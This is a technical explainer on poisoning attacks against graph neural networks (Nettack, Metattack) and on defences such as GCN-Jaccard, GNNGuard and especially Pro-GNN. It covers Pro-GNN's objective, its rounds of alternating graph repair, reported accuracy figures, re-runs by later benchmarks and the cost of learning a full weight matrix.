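# Repairing a poisoned graph while a graph neural network trains

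## Background: graph neural networks, poisoned edges and alternating repair

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data made of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that follow one another, or atoms that share a bond. The items are the nodes of a graph and the links are its edges. The network computes a numerical description of each node by combining the node's attributes with those of its neighbours. After k rounds, the description draws on all nodes within k steps. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use such networks, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

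Because a graph neural network relies on each node's neighbours, someone who can add or delete a few edges before training can spoil the resulting classifier without access to its code. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of credit card fraudsters who disguise themselves by making a few transactions with high-credit users. Many defences try to clean the graph. One family does so during training, alternating between training a classifier on the graph and using that classifier to help edit the graph. Whether this works depends largely on how much a classifier trained on damaged data can still reveal about the damage.

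### Node classification on a citation graph

A collection of scientific papers can be represented as a graph in which each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. Each paper also has a feature vector of zeros and ones that records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. A few papers are labeled with their subject. Node classification means predicting the class of every node in the graph when only some nodes have labels.

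In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) addressed this problem with the graph convolutional network (GCN), which is still the usual target in attack experiments. One of their datasets was Cora, which has 2,708 papers in seven classes. They ignored the direction of citations and trained on 20 labelled papers per class. Training also used the words and citations of the unlabelled papers, but not their classes.

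Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per node whose entry is 1 where two nodes are linked and 0 elsewhere. (Some defences later replace the ones with fractions, to make a link weaker.) Write $X$ for the table of features. The two-layer GCN is then

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

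Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives each node a link to itself, so that its own features count alongside its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's degree, which is its number of links, including the self-link. Multiplying by $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ on both sides divides each link's weight by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, which keeps well-connected nodes from dominating. The product $\hat{A}X$ replaces every node's features with something close to an average over the node and its neighbours. The learned weights $W^{(0)}$ mix those averages into a small set of hidden features, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A second multiplication by $\hat{A}$ averages again, which brings in information from two steps away. $W^{(1)}$ then produces one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$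 until the predictions fit the known labels, but the formula treats every edge as genuine.

Averaging over neighbours helps because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. The opposite tendency is called heterophily. On Cora, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy for the GCN and 55.1% for the same kind of network without the graph. On Pubmed, another citation graph, the gain was smaller, from 71.4% to 79.0%.

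An attacker exploits the same averaging. Suppose that each paper has a single feature between 0 and 1, and that the classifier assigns papers above 0.5 to neural networks and the others to theory. A neural-networks paper has the value 0.6 and one neighbour with the value 0.8, so the average is 0.7. If an attacker links it to a theory paper with the value 0, the average drops to 1.4 divided by 3, about 0.47, and the paper changes class. Deleting the genuine link instead would lower the average only to 0.6, and the paper would keep its class. A paper with nineteen neighbours and the same average of 0.7 would fall only to 0.67 after the false link, which is why well-connected nodes are harder to attack. The GCN weights its terms by degree and works in hundreds of dimensions, but the mechanism is the same.

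Four graphs recur in this literature: the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and Polblogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes. Polblogs has no node features. Experimenters often keep only a graph's largest connected component, the biggest set of nodes that all have paths to one another. Cora's has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. Each node in it has about four neighbours on average, so one false edge matters a lot. Several of the attack papers use Cora-ML, a close variant of Cora.

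### How an attacker poisons the graph

Structural poisoning means adding or deleting edges before training so that the trained classifier makes more errors. In an evasion attack, the classifier has already been trained on the clean graph, its weights stay fixed, and the attacker alters only the graph used for prediction. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argued that poisoning is the realistic case for node classification, because the nodes under attack are part of the training data and whoever uses the altered graph will normally train on it.

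Poisoning is a bilevel optimisation problem, one optimisation problem that contains another. In the notation of Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat{G}\in\Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\hat{G})\big).$$

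Here $G$ is the original graph, $\hat{G}$ the poisoned one, and $f_\theta$ a classifier with weights $\theta$. The right-hand part describes ordinary training, in which the victim finds the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the known labels on whatever graph it receives. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses that graph so that the trained weights perform badly. The set $\Phi(G)$ contains the graphs that the attacker may produce. The attacker can change only a limited number of edges, cannot cut any node off entirely, and must keep the degree distribution almost unchanged, so that the changes do not stand out. The perturbation rate is the number of changed edges as a share of the original edges. On Cora's largest component, a rate of 5% means about 253 edges.

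The problem is hard because classifier training is nested inside it. To learn exactly how much flipping one edge would help, the attacker would have to flip it and train a classifier from scratch, and Cora's largest component has about three million pairs of nodes to try, even without considering combinations. The two attacks that most defences are tested against get around this in different ways.

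Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, attacks chosen nodes. The attacker trains a simplified GCN without the ReLU step on the clean graph, then holds its weights fixed. In this surrogate model, the effect of flipping a single edge on the target's class scores can be computed exactly and quickly. The algorithm scores every permitted change to edges or node features, makes the one that most favours a wrong class, and repeats until the budget runs out. A direct attack changes the target's own links or features, while an influence attack changes only those of some of its neighbours. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, direct attacks on Cora-ML cut the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%, and influence attacks cut it to 67%.

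Those figures come from a large attack budget and a particular choice of targets. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual way of picking targets underrepresents high-degree nodes and so makes attacks look stronger than they are. Its own target set includes both the most and the least connected nodes. When Nettack changed only one edge per target on Cora, a GCN misclassified 33.5% of the targets under poisoning and 29.6% under evasion. These rates are still alarming, but they are far below 99%.

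The attack of Zügner and Günnemann, which later papers call Metattack, lowers accuracy across the whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and differentiates through training. The attacker trains a surrogate model for 100 steps of gradient descent, then backpropagates through all of them to compute the meta-gradient, which measures how the final loss would respond to a small change in each entry of the matrix. The algorithm flips the edge that would do the most damage according to the meta-gradient, retrains the surrogate from scratch, and repeats until it has used up its budget. Since the attacker does not know the classes of the unlabelled nodes, the strongest version uses a model's predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were the true classes.

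At a perturbation rate of 5%, Metattack raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on Polblogs. On Citeseer, the attack at the same rate made the GCN less accurate than a simple baseline that ignores the graph.

Both attacks mostly add edges, and mostly between unlike nodes. Of the changes that Metattack made to Cora-ML, about 81% were insertions. Insertions between nodes of different classes made up 71.4% of all changes, and deletions between nodes of the same class made up 15.3%. One reason, shown in the toy example above, is that an unlike neighbour pulls the average towards the wrong value, whereas a deletion only removes some of the support for the right one. Another is that Cora's largest component has 5,069 edges to delete and about three million absent ones to insert, so the most harmful change is likely to be an insertion. *Adversarial Examples on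 Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds that attackers gain more from edges than from altering single features because an edge shifts every feature of the target at once. It gives the example of a Nettack attack on a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours. Nettack deleted the link to a paper with similar vocabulary and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

Edges between classes differ in how much damage they do. Zügner and Günnemann also tried a baseline that uses all the true class labels, randomly deleting edges within classes and inserting edges between them. At 5%, it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. They also compared the adversarial edges (those the attacker added) with the clean ones on path length, centrality and the degrees of their endpoints, and found no clear separation on any of these. A defender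 who looks only at the graph's structure therefore has little to distinguish them by. Their paper left open why the chosen edges are so destructive.

### Filtering by similarity or by rank

The simplest defence, GCN-Jaccard from Wu and colleagues, relies on the fact that attackers tend to connect unlike nodes. For each edge in a citation graph, it computes the Jaccard similarity of the two papers, which is the number of words that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. It deletes every edge with a similarity of zero and then trains an ordinary GCN. This single round of editing before training is called one-pass cleaning, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of edges. On 40 target nodes in Cora-ML under Nettack, the filter raised accuracy from 2.5% to 60%. On the clean graph, accuracy was 80.7% with the filter and 80.9% without it. The method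 can't be used on Polblogs, which has no node features, and an attacker who knows the threshold can choose pairs that pass it.

GCN-SVD uses the adjacency matrix itself. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one layers, each with a size called its singular value. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues observed in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* that Nettack mainly disturbs the small layers, so they keep the $r$ largest, discard the rest, and retrain the GCN on the result. They reason that $n$ changed edges around a single node form a pattern whose largest singular value is $\sqrt{n}$. Nettack can change up to $d+2$ edges, where $d$ is the target's degree, so the pattern should vanish whenever the smallest layer kept has a singular value above $\sqrt{d+2}$. This argument is a heuristic, because the layers of a sum of two matrices are not simply the layers of each. But most nodes have low degrees, which keeps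 this threshold low, and the method does work against Nettack. On Citeseer, it cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 36%.

Metattack is harder for it to handle because changes all over the graph also enlarge the large singular values, and Jin and colleagues warn that such simple preprocessing may fail against global attacks. Another practical drawback is that the low-rank matrix is dense, as *GARNET* (2022) notes, with some weight between nearly every pair of nodes. For Cora's largest component, it has about six million nonzero entries, compared with ten thousand in the original.

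*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) moved the filter inside the network. In every layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current descriptions of each edge's two endpoints, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It rescales these similarities within each neighbourhood to use them as weights, sets the weights of the most suspicious edges to zero, and blends the result with the previous layer's weights to steady training. An edge between dissimilar papers therefore carries little or no information, and its weight changes as the descriptions do.

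In their worked example, a paper on peer-to-peer networks had four citations, all within its own field, internet technology. Nettack added four fake links to papers on artificial intelligence, and a retrained network put the paper in that class. With GNNGuard, a network retrained on the same poisoned graph classified the paper correctly. Against Metattack on Cora, GNNGuard helped much more when the attack was larger. It raised the GCN's accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6% at a perturbation rate of 5%, and from 53.1% to 72.9% at 25%. In the one-change test of Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard reduced the share of misclassified targets from 33.5% to 7.5%.

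Similarity filters of this kind assume homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike, and *GARNET* reports that defences based on this assumption do rather poorly where linked nodes tend to differ. Zhang and Zitnik adapted GNNGuard to one such setting by comparing the nodes' structural roles instead of their features. Attackers' preference for inserting edges, at least, seems dependable. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found it even in attacks designed against defended models.

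### Alternating repair

A word-overlap score is fixed before training begins, so it cannot use the class that a trained classifier predicts for each node. An edge between two nodes with confidently different predictions is suspect even if the papers share some vocabulary. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) collects five ways to score edges for removal, two of which need a trained surrogate model. Jin and colleagues also object that a graph cleaned once, before training, may not be the best graph for the classifier trained on it.

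Before settling on their filter, Wu and colleagues experimented with one Cora-ML paper that a GCN misclassified with a confidence of 0.998 after an attack by Nettack. They trained the edge weights along with the network's weights, starting from the poisoned graph and changing nothing else. The GCN then classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912, and most of the links to papers with no words in common ended up with low weights. A single node proves little, but the experiment showed that ordinary training can lower the weights of false edges when it is allowed to adjust them.

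Alternating repair makes the idea explicit by repeating two steps, training the classifier on the current graph and editing the graph with the help of that classifier. Written out in full, a round looks like this:

1. Train the classifier on the current graph.
2. Score each existing edge, using the classifier's predictions or internal descriptions, often together with feature similarity.
3. Remove the edges with the worst scores, or reduce their weights.
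4. Score candidate edges, pairs of unlinked nodes that the defence considers linking.
5. Add the best candidates.
6. Retrain on the edited graph, and return to step 2 until the graph settles or a budget runs out.

Few systems carry out every step in this form. Some only remove edges, and some adjust edge weights continuously instead of making yes-or-no decisions. Adding good edges is much harder than removing bad ones. In Cora's largest component, a defence has a few thousand existing edges to check, most of them clean, but three million pairs to consider when adding edges. Most of those pairs consist of papers from different classes, so the defence has to narrow down the candidates before scoring them.

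The procedure is circular because the classifier that guides the repair learned from the poisoned graph. Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on clean Cora-ML and another on a version with a quarter of its edges changed, then applied each set to both graphs. The clean weights reached 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while the poisoned weights reached 52% on the clean graph. Nearly all the damage was therefore in the weights. Restoring the graph perfectly would do little for a classifier already trained on the poisoned one, so a repair has to include retraining. Until the classifier is retrained, its edge scores come from the damaged weights.

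Suppose an attacker links a neural-networks paper to several theory papers, and the classifier trained on this graph now predicts theory for it. Based on the predicted classes, the false edges seem to join papers of the same class, while the paper's genuine citations seem to join papers of different classes. A repair that relied on those predictions alone would wrongly remove the genuine edges and might wrongly add edges to more theory papers. The next round of training would then start from a worse graph than the first.

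The loop can also help the defender. At a perturbation rate of 5%, the GCN on Cora-ML still classified about three in four papers correctly, so much of what its predictions imply about edges is sound. If the first round removes adversarial edges at a higher rate than clean ones, the second classifier trains on a better graph and can assess the remaining edges more accurately. Using node features or known labels to score edges also helps. A purely structural attack changes neither, so these scores are less exposed to the circularity than scores based on predicted classes.

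Repair can aim to restore the original graph or to produce a graph on which a classifier does well, and papers do not always keep these aims apart. Jin and colleagues, for example, state their problem as learning a clean structure in order to improve classification. But the two aims can conflict. Real citation graphs contain some edges between papers with nothing in common, and Wu and colleagues found that deleting these does little harm and occasionally improves a prediction, though it takes the graph further from the original. The aims can also differ when the attacker has deleted edges. About a fifth of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were deletions, and undoing them exactly would mean finding a few dozen or a few hundred specific pairs among millions, but a new link to some other paper of the same class may help the classifier just as much. Even knowing every node's class would not be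 enough to restore the original graph, since roughly one in nine of the edges that Metattack inserted joined nodes of the same class.

The two aims also call for different measurements. Checking a restoration requires the list of the attacker's changes, which exists only in an experiment, while checking a classifier requires only some nodes with known labels. All the accuracy figures above measure classification, which is the right aim for someone who wants papers sorted by subject. An investigator who wants to know which transactions a fraudster forged needs restoration, and for that purpose an invented edge is a false record, even if it helps the classifier.

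## Pro-GNN: learning edge weights and the classifier in turn

Pro-GNN, short for Property GNN, implemented alternating repair in 2020, and later papers still use it as a standard comparison. Jin and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no edges of the poisoned graph with weights between 0 and 1. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the weights with the classifier fixed and adjusting the classifier with the weights fixed. Every pair of nodes has a weight, whether or not they are linked, so Pro-GNN can create new edges as well as weaken false ones.

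### What the attack changes in the graph

Before designing the defence, Jin and colleagues measured what Metattack does to a graph. Among other changes, the singular values of the adjacency matrix grew and its rank rose quickly as the attack proceeded. The rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to the full matrix. In a citation graph, papers in the same field tend to cite the same works, so their rows look alike and a few rank-one matrices describe most of them. A link between two unrelated fields fits none of these patterns.

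A rise in rank is weak evidence by itself, since random new edges could also cause one. The more useful result is that removing adversarial edges from the poisoned graph lowered its rank faster than removing clean edges did. Rank therefore seems to reflect a difference that Zügner and Günnemann's structural measures had missed.

The other measurement showed that Metattack tended to link nodes whose features differ a lot, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues had seen under Nettack. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning*, later found that the average feature difference across a graph's edges rises with the perturbation rate. They also proved that in an idealised graph, where nodes of the same class have identical features, adding a link from a node to another class raises the average feature difference around that node,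 and so does deleting a link within its own class.

### The objective

Let $A$ be the poisoned adjacency matrix and $S$ the table of weights that Pro-GNN learns. $S$ must be symmetric, with every entry between 0 and 1. Pro-GNN looks for the $S$ and the classifier weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GNN}}(\theta,S,X,\mathcal{Y}_L).$$

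The four Greek letters in front of the terms are settings that the user chooses, and they determine how much each term counts.

The first term keeps $S$ close to the graph that the defender received. It sums the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices, so an edge whose weight falls from 1 to 0.6 adds 0.16 for each of its two entries. The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed changes few edges, so the clean graph can't differ much from the received one. But the received graph is poisoned, so the term also pulls adversarial edges back towards 1 and edges that the attacker deleted back towards 0.

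The second term is the sum of all the edge weights, which favours sparse graphs. It penalizes every weight at the same rate, so it doesn't distinguish adversarial edges from clean ones.

The third is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $S$. It is the usual substitute for rank, which is awkward to minimise because it counts the nonzero singular values and so changes in jumps. Minimising the nuclear norm reduces every singular value and drives the small ones to zero.

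The fourth term measures feature smoothness, meaning how similar linked nodes are. $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from $S$, and written out the term is

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$ and $d_i$ is the total weight of its links. A heavy link between two papers with different vocabularies is expensive. The division by the square root of the degree serves the same purpose as in the GCN.

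The last term is the ordinary training loss on the labelled nodes $\mathcal{Y}_L$. Only this term contains $\theta$, so the classifier can influence the graph only through it. Jin and colleagues argue that it helps the repair because the attacker aimed to make this loss large. Pro-GNN computes it from true labels and uses no pseudo-labels, which limits the circularity of alternating repair. Some circularity remains because the effect of a change in $S$ on the loss depends on classifier weights shaped by training on the poisoned graph.

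### One round of the algorithm

Pro-GNN starts with $S$ equal to the poisoned graph and with random classifier weights. Each round then has five steps:

1. Take a gradient step on $S$ that reduces the closeness, smoothness and classification terms, with the classifier held fixed.
2. Subtract a small amount, $\eta\beta$, from every singular value of $S$, and set any that would become negative to zero.
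3. Move every entry of $S$ towards zero by $\eta\alpha$, and set any that would cross zero to zero.
4. Average $S$ with its transpose to make it symmetric, then raise negative entries to 0 and lower entries above 1 to 1.
5. Take $\tau$ gradient steps on the classifier weights, with $S$ held fixed.

Here $\eta$ is the step size for the graph. The sparsity and low-rank terms have their own steps because they are meant to push matrix entries and singular values, respectively, to zero, where their gradients are not well defined. Steps 2 and 3 instead apply each term's proximal operator, which gives the exact matrix that best balances a lower penalty against staying near the current matrix.

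A small example shows what the two shrinking steps do. Papers 1 and 2 both link to papers 3 and 4, while papers 5 and 6 link only to each other. Put papers 1, 2 and 5 in the rows and papers 3, 4 and 6 in the columns. With 0.5 subtracted from the singular values and then 0.1 from the entries, the table changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.75&0\\0.75&0.75&0\\0&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.65&0.65&0\\0.65&0.65&0\\0&0&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

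The singular values of the first table are 2, 1 and 0. The value 2 belongs to the block of four links and the value 1 to the single link. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 1.5 and 0.5, so the block keeps three quarters of its weight and the single link keeps half. The second step then subtracts 0.1 from every link. In practice the amounts subtracted are much smaller, and the gradient step pulls the weights back towards 1 between rounds, but a link that shares no pattern with others still loses weight fastest. This is useful if the link between papers 5 and 6 is adversarial but harmful if it is an unusual, genuine citation, and the low-rank step treats both cases the same way.

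The same step can also create links. Suppose that paper 2 links to paper 3 but not to paper 4, and that everything else about the first four papers is as before:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.78&0.55\\0.55&0.22\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.68&0.45\\0.45&0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values fall from 1.62 and 0.62 to 1.12 and 0.12. The second layer nearly disappears, so the first dominates. In the first layer, a paper that resembles paper 1 in one link also resembles it in the other, so the absent link between papers 2 and 4 ends up with a weight of 0.12. Pro-GNN has partly restored that link if the attacker had deleted it, but otherwise has added an edge that was never in the original graph.

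Two other terms can give an absent edge a positive weight. The classification loss does so when mixing one node's features into another's would move a labelled node towards its known class. In a two-layer GCN, apart from effects through the degrees, this applies only to pairs in which one member is a labelled node or a neighbour of one. The smoothness term can also do so, because it divides by degree. Each weight in the formula multiplies a square, which is never negative, so without that division a new edge could never lower the penalty. If two papers have identical vocabulary and each is linked only to a paper with which it shares no words, a new link between the two raises their degrees, which reduces the penalty from their mismatched links and lowers the total. The closeness and sparsity terms penalise every new weight, so a new edge remains only where the other terms outweigh them.

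Pro-GNN therefore removes edges by lowering their weights. Step 3 can bring an edge's weight to exactly zero, but the weight may also settle at a value such as 0.4, in which case the edge still passes information in that proportion. Listing the forged edges would require choosing a cut-off. The GCN's self-links keep their weight of 1, so a node's own features count for more as its other links weaken. If all of $S$ reached zero, Pro-GNN would be an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph.

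### Accuracy under attack

Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN on Cora, Citeseer, Polblogs and Pubmed. They randomly assigned 10% of the nodes to training, 10% to validation and 80% to testing, and averaged ten runs. Metattack changed 0 to 25% of the edges, in steps of five percentage points. On Pubmed they used an approximation of the attack to save time and memory. They tuned the defences' settings on the validation nodes.

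The table gives their accuracy figures for Cora, in per cent. The "no smoothness" column is Pro-GNN with $\lambda=0$, and the last column is a one-pass version that learns the graph first and then trains the classifier.

| Perturbation rate | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN, no smoothness | Pro-GNN | Pro-GNN, one-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 73.3 |
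| 5% | 76.6 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 73.7 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 75.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 69.7 | 70.6 |

At 25%, Pro-GNN leads the GCN by 22 points, but the GCN is a weak baseline at that level. A network that ignores the graph and classifies each paper by its words alone scored 62.1%, so deleting every edge would have recovered about 15 of those points. Pro-GNN beat that network by more than seven points, while GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD both fell short of it. This is good evidence that Pro-GNN still extracts useful information from a heavily poisoned graph. The order was the same on Citeseer, where the GCN scored 56.9%, the network without the graph 63.8% and Pro-GNN 69.0%. On Pubmed, classifying by words alone came close to Pro-GNN, with 84.1% against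 about 87%, while the GCN scored 75.5%.

Without an attack, Pro-GNN was slightly less accurate than the GCN, by half a point on Cora and 2.5 points on Polblogs (93.2% against 95.7%). Polblogs has no node features, so the version tested there omits the smoothness term and relies on the graph's structure. That was enough to withstand a light attack, with Pro-GNN staying at 93.3% at a perturbation rate of 5% while the GCN fell to 73.1%. At a rate of 25%, Pro-GNN fell to 63.2%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

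Pro-GNN's loss of accuracy can be much larger on graphs with little homophily. *OpenGSL* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared thirteen methods that learn a graph along with a classifier, using only clean data. On Roman-empire, where only 5% of edges join nodes of the same class, Pro-GNN scored 56.2% and a GCN scored 70.4%. On the social network Flickr, Pro-GNN scored 52.9% and the GCN 61.6%. Penalties that favour links between similar nodes are poorly suited to graphs like these.

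Jin and colleagues also ran Nettack against test nodes with more than ten neighbours, changing one to five edges per target. Pro-GNN did best in most cases. With five changes per target on Citeseer, it beat the GCN by 23% and the other defences by 11%. These attacks are fairly mild, since five edges are fewer than half of what each target already had, and Nettack's original limit was the target's degree plus two. With random false edges in place of the attack, Pro-GNN did best at every noise level up to 100%. But *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found that attacks designed with knowledge of the defence weaken Pro-GNN considerably.

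To check that the learned graph was responsible for these results, Jin and colleagues plotted the weights that Pro-GNN had assigned on Pubmed and Polblogs after Metattack. Adversarial edges had much lower weights than clean ones. The plots cover only edges in the poisoned graph, so they don't show how much weight Pro-GNN gave to pairs that had never been linked, or how much of that weight was misplaced.

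There is some indirect evidence that Pro-GNN's learned matrix contains information from the papers' words and labels as well as their citations. Zhou and colleagues used the matrix learned on clean Cora for label propagation, a simple method that spreads known labels along edges and does not use features. Accuracy rose from 60.3% on the original graph to 75.9%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) re-ran the Metattack experiment for *GSLB*, a benchmark of sixteen graph-learning methods, and got much less favourable results for Pro-GNN. They attacked the largest components of Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs at rates of up to 20%. On Cora at 20%, Pro-GNN scored 61.1% and the plain GCN 62.0%, where Jin and colleagues had reported 73.3% and 59.6%. On Citeseer at the same rate, both scored 57.5%. Pro-GNN kept a clear lead only on Polblogs, where it scored 84.7% against the GCN's 71.8% at a 10% attack rate.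 Tuning is a plausible cause of the gap between the two studies, since Pro-GNN has four weights to balance and the best balance may differ from one poisoned graph to another. The 2020 figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how Pro-GNN will perform in a new experiment.

### Which terms do the work

The table above shows that at a perturbation rate of 5%, Pro-GNN did slightly better on Cora without the feature smoothness term. At 25%, removing the term lowered accuracy by 13 points to 56.5%, below the network that ignores the graph. So under heavy attack, Pro-GNN's result on Cora depends largely on the same observation as GCN-Jaccard's, that adversarial edges join papers with different words. Pro-GNN makes better use of this observation, reaching 69.7% against GCN-Jaccard's 60.8%, perhaps because it can reduce an edge's weight partially, while GCN-Jaccard has to keep or delete the edge.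 On Citeseer, removing the smoothness term at the same rate lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 points.

Jin and colleagues also tested each term alone on Cora and Citeseer, setting the other three coefficients to zero. The low-rank term did best, and smoothness also performed far better than a plain GCN. Sparsity barely helped under light attack and helped somewhat under heavy attack. That fits its inability to tell edges apart, since it can only reduce the influence of the graph as a whole, which helps once the graph is bad enough.

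By contrast, the classification loss used alone worked better at low perturbation rates and got worse as the rate rose. This fits the circularity of alternating repair. Once the attack has spoiled the classifier, its gradient is a poor guide for repairing the graph, and the closeness term keeps restoring the adversarial edges.

Accuracy depends heavily on the settings. On Cora at a rate of 10%, a well-chosen $\beta$ for the low-rank term raised accuracy by more than ten points over omitting the term, but values that were too small or too large lost this benefit. Large values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ sharply reduced accuracy. Jin and colleagues point out that increasing either one without limit would produce an empty graph.

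These experiments did not test the closeness term, because every version included it. Yang and colleagues kept Pro-GNN's algorithm and most of its objective but changed this term so that $S$ has to resemble the normalised adjacency matrix and its second and third powers. An entry in the second power is large when two nodes share many neighbours, whether or not they are linked. A single false edge between unrelated nodes completely changes one entry of the original matrix but accounts for only a small part of the graph's two-step and three-step connections.

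At a perturbation rate of 25%, their version reached 71.5% on Cora, against 69.7% for Pro-GNN, and 83.0% on Polblogs, against 63.2%. The large gain on Polblogs suggests that keeping the learned graph close to the poisoned one was a weakness of Pro-GNN, at least where no features were available to correct it. When Yang and colleagues used one reference matrix at a time, closeness to the original graph worked best under light attack but much less well as the rate rose, while the higher powers held up better. Their figures for the GCN match those of Jin and colleagues after rounding, and their figures for Pro-GNN match whichever of its two versions, with or without the smoothness term, had scored higher at each rate. They therefore seem to have taken both sets of figures from the earlier paper, so the comparison does not help settle the doubts raised by the re-run.

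### Joint learning against one-pass cleaning

Jin and colleagues base their case for alternation on the last two columns of the table. The one-pass version minimises the same objective without the classification loss, then trains a GCN on the resulting graph. At a perturbation rate of 5%, the joint version scored 82.3% and the one-pass version 73.7%. The lead shrank to five points at 10%, one point at 15% and almost nothing at 20%. At 25% the one-pass version was ahead, 70.6% to 69.7%, but the joint version's scores varied by 1.7 points from run to run, so the difference may be chance.

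The results support a narrower claim than Jin and colleagues' conclusion that learning the graph and the classifier together helps to defend against attacks, because the one-pass version is a strangely weak baseline. On the clean graph it scored 73.3%, ten points below a GCN with no defence. At a 5% perturbation rate it was three points below the undefended GCN, so its cleaning had done more harm than the attack. GCN-Jaccard, a much simpler one-pass method, reached 79.1% at that rate.

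The settings probably explain this. If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are close to zero, the first stage returns its input graph almost unchanged and the second trains an ordinary GCN on it, which scores 83.5% on clean Cora. Tuning the one-pass version for light attacks would therefore have found settings that score about as well or better. Its accuracy hardly changed between 0 and 20% perturbation, as happens when a defence suppresses so much of the graph that the attack has little effect.

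Seen this way, the 8.6-point lead at 5% shows that the classification loss keeps the other penalties from ruining a mostly sound graph. Involving the classifier helps because it can keep edges that look odd by rank or vocabulary but help to predict the known labels. The lead tells us less about whether alternation beats one-pass cleaning in general. It disappears at higher rates, which fits the idea that a damaged classifier has little to contribute. A simpler explanation also fits, in which heavy shrinking is wrong for a clean graph and right for a badly poisoned one. Tuning both versions separately at each perturbation rate would help to distinguish these explanations.

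The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of two differences. Unlike the one-pass version, the joint version lets the classifier influence the graph and never retrains the classifier from scratch on the finished graph, so traces of the early, more poisoned rounds could persist in its weights. On clean data, Zhou and colleagues let Pro-GNN learn its graph jointly and then trained a new GCN on that graph. On Cora, the new GCN scored 82.6%, compared with 80.3% for Pro-GNN's own classifier and 82.0% for a GCN on the original graph. On BlogCatalog, a social network with less homophily, the new GCN scored 71.7%, compared with 73.4% for Pro-GNN's classifier and 76.1% for a GCN on the original graph. Retraining may matter more after an attack, when the early rounds do more damage, but these experiments didn't test that.

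### The cost of a full matrix

$S$ has an entry for every pair of nodes, so its size grows with the square of the number of nodes. For Cora's largest component, $S$ has 6.2 million entries and takes up about 25 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format. For Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, it has 389 million entries and takes up about 1.6 gigabytes. The gradient and the factors of the singular value decomposition are additional matrices of the same size.

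Time is a worse problem because step 2 needs the singular values of $S$, so the algorithm decomposes the whole matrix again in every round. The number of operations in a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Pubmed has about eight times as many nodes as Cora's largest component, so each decomposition takes roughly 500 times as many operations. A GCN on the original graph needs no decomposition and processes only the edges that exist.

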